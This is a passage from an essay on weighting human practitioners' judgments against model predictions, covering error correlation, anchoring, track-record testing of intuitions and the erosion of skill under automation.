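At a correlation of 0.2, if the program estimates 10 hours and the plumber 12, the best combined estimate is about 10.5. The plumber is less accurate than the program, but his estimate still gets about a quarter of the weight because he tends to make different mistakes. If the correlation reaches s_m ÷ s_h, which is 0.67 here, his estimate adds nothing.

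An overseer might therefore benefit from making a model less like the practitioner. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) experiments with this by withholding background information from a language model or telling it to avoid a human forecaster's reasoning. Withholding information will probably make the model less accurate, but combining it with the practitioner can still give a better estimate. If the program's spread rose from 1 to 1.1 hours while the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.2, the best combination would still have about 7 percent less error variance than the original program alone.

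Shared errors also explain why asking more people may not help. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had 15 experts predict which version of a web page had done better in real tests with users. If the judgments of n people have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judgments. The experts' correlation was 0.54, so all 15 were worth about 1.8. Their majority vote was right in 24 of 50 cases. Language models made similar mistakes, apparently because they had picked up the same folk wisdom about what makes a good page. If a practitioner and a model agree on a question like this, the overseer has learned very little.

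The formula works only if the overseer has already corrected any regular bias, such as a plumber's habit of guessing two hours too many. The overseer has to estimate the spreads and the correlation from past cases, and a few dozen cases give only rough values. The weight is also an average over ordinary disagreements. If the plumber has just seen that the cellar is flooded, the equivalent of Meehl's broken leg, his estimate deserves far more than a quarter of the weight.

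### Hunches without reasons

If overseers give weight only to the reasons a practitioner can state for disagreeing with a model, they repeat the knowledge engineers' mistake of treating what an expert said as all that the expert knew. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, so an overseer who insisted on a reason would have dismissed them when they were right. Researchers took them through particular incidents and found a range of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

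But an overseer who gives weight to every hunch ignores the evidence from past overrides, in which most bail judges and hiring managers did worse than the model they overruled.

The best approach is to judge hunches by their results. An overseer can record a practitioner's call and later check whether it was right, even if the practitioner never explains it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses a similar idea. It treats people's decisions as a stand-in for private information that nobody can list, and checks whether those decisions add anything to what the model already has. An overseer could then give weight to the nurse's "I don't like the look of him" on the same basis as a laboratory test.

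The practitioner should record her judgment before she sees the model's answer, because the answer may pull her toward it. Kahneman and Klein illustrate this effect, called anchoring, with estimates of the average price of a German car. They expect the estimates to differ by about $35,000 depending on whether an earlier question mentioned $100,000 or $30,000. People influenced this way confidently deny it. A nurse who has already seen a reassuring score may honestly report less worry than she otherwise would have, and her errors will then resemble the model's. Recording a judgment first takes time, so a busy ward might do it only for a sample of patients, using a single number from 0 to 10.

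The overseer also needs a log of what happened in every case, including those where the practitioner agreed with the model. A log of overrides alone can't show how often she missed something. A successful warning can look like a false alarm when the nurse's worry brings a doctor in time and the patient recovers. The log should therefore record what the doctor found on arrival as well as how the patient was the next day.

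Judging any one person from such a log takes a long time. Suppose a doctor is right in 70 percent of the informative pairs, those where the two calls differ and the two outcomes differ. The overseer would need about 40 such pairs for an 80 percent chance of distinguishing this skill from luck at the usual 5 percent significance level. In the study of bleeding patients, only 44 of 1,000 pairs were informative. At that rate, collecting 40 would take roughly 1,800 patients, more than a single doctor is likely to see in years. Hospitals will therefore usually have to judge a group, such as experienced nurses on surgical wards, and accept that some of its members are better than others.

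When the practitioner and the model disagree, quick further evidence is often more useful than a better estimate of how much weight to give each. Tonight, the doctor can walk to the ward or have someone take the man's blood pressure again. Shah and colleagues note that their method can value an extra test or a second reader in the same way as a practitioner's opinion, by how much it is likely to improve the decision. A ten-minute visit is worthwhile if there is a reasonable chance that it will reveal something serious, but it is worth little if the doctor would do the same thing whatever it showed.

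Another difficulty is that a language model can produce five fluent paragraphs in support of a low risk estimate within seconds, while the nurse, who has other patients to see, gives one sentence. Kahneman and Klein warned that people present judgments too assertively when their evidence is repetitive and flimsy, and that listeners tend to trust those judgments too much. Five paragraphs based on the same chart are still one piece of evidence. The overseer could compare the two predictions and track records before reading any arguments, or ask the model for the strongest case for the nurse's view from the same chart. If the model can produce equally good arguments for both sides, its fluency is no reason to prefer either. These precautions are sensible, but an overseer should check that they improve decisions before relying on them.

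### When nobody sees the outcome

Some decisions never produce a clear result. A company that rejects a design won't find out how it would have sold, and a strategy may take 20 years to succeed or fail. In these cases the overseer can't run the matched-pair test or estimate a weight.

Agreement among experts is a risky guide to how much weight they deserve. The 15 web page experts agreed strongly but were right about half the time. Seniority is a risky guide too if the senior people never received feedback either.

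The overseer can still look for a related task with observable outcomes. An engineer who can't prove that a bridge design will last a century may have a good record of predicting which parts of existing bridges need repair. That record is some evidence of skill, but expertise can be fractionated, so the skill may not carry over to design. If a choice is easy to reverse, the overseer can also get the missing feedback from a small trial. The scientists in Cumbria could have fenced in a few sheep for a week before building an experiment that depended on fencing them.

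For a large decision that can't be tried out, Kahneman and Klein suggest a premortem, in which the team imagines that the plan has failed badly and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. A practitioner with a vague worry can then raise it without claiming that the plan will fail. The exercise doesn't show whose worry is correct, but it may turn up something the team can check.

### Losing the practice that makes a practitioner

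The conditions for skilled intuition also suggest how people could lose it. If a model reads every chart and nurses see only the patients it flags, new nurses get much less practice at noticing trouble themselves. They also learn from a distorted sample, because they rarely see the patients the model wrongly passed over. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that operators become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. This evidence doesn't show how quickly people lose a skill, but inattentive people get little useful practice.

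Know-how that people learn only by working beside someone can disappear within a generation. Nisbet reports that during the long restrictions on sheep sales, many of the hill farmers' children became joiners, electricians or chefs. They left because of economic pressure, not automation, but a hospital that stopped training nurses to watch patients would also stop passing on this kind of know-how.

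The weighting formula could hide this loss. Practitioners make larger errors as they get less practice, and their errors become more like the model's as they learn more from it. If the plumber's spread rose to 2 hours and the correlation to 0.5, his best weight would be zero. An overseer who measured it then would correctly conclude that he added nothing, and might stop asking him. If changes in the houses or boilers later made the program unreliable, nobody could notice. Kahneman and Klein thought that algorithms should stay under human supervision partly because conditions change.

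The overseer could reserve some cases for practitioners to handle alone. In the original plumbing example, with a correlation of 0.2, leaving 5 percent of jobs to the plumber's unaided estimate would raise the average squared error by about 9 percent. That increase may be acceptable for estimates of working time but not for decisions about sick patients. Recording the practitioner's judgment before showing her the model's answer also gives her practice, and it sacrifices less accuracy because the final decision still uses both. To learn from this practice, she must also find out what happened to the patient, and she may take less care over a judgment if she knows that the model will answer anyway.
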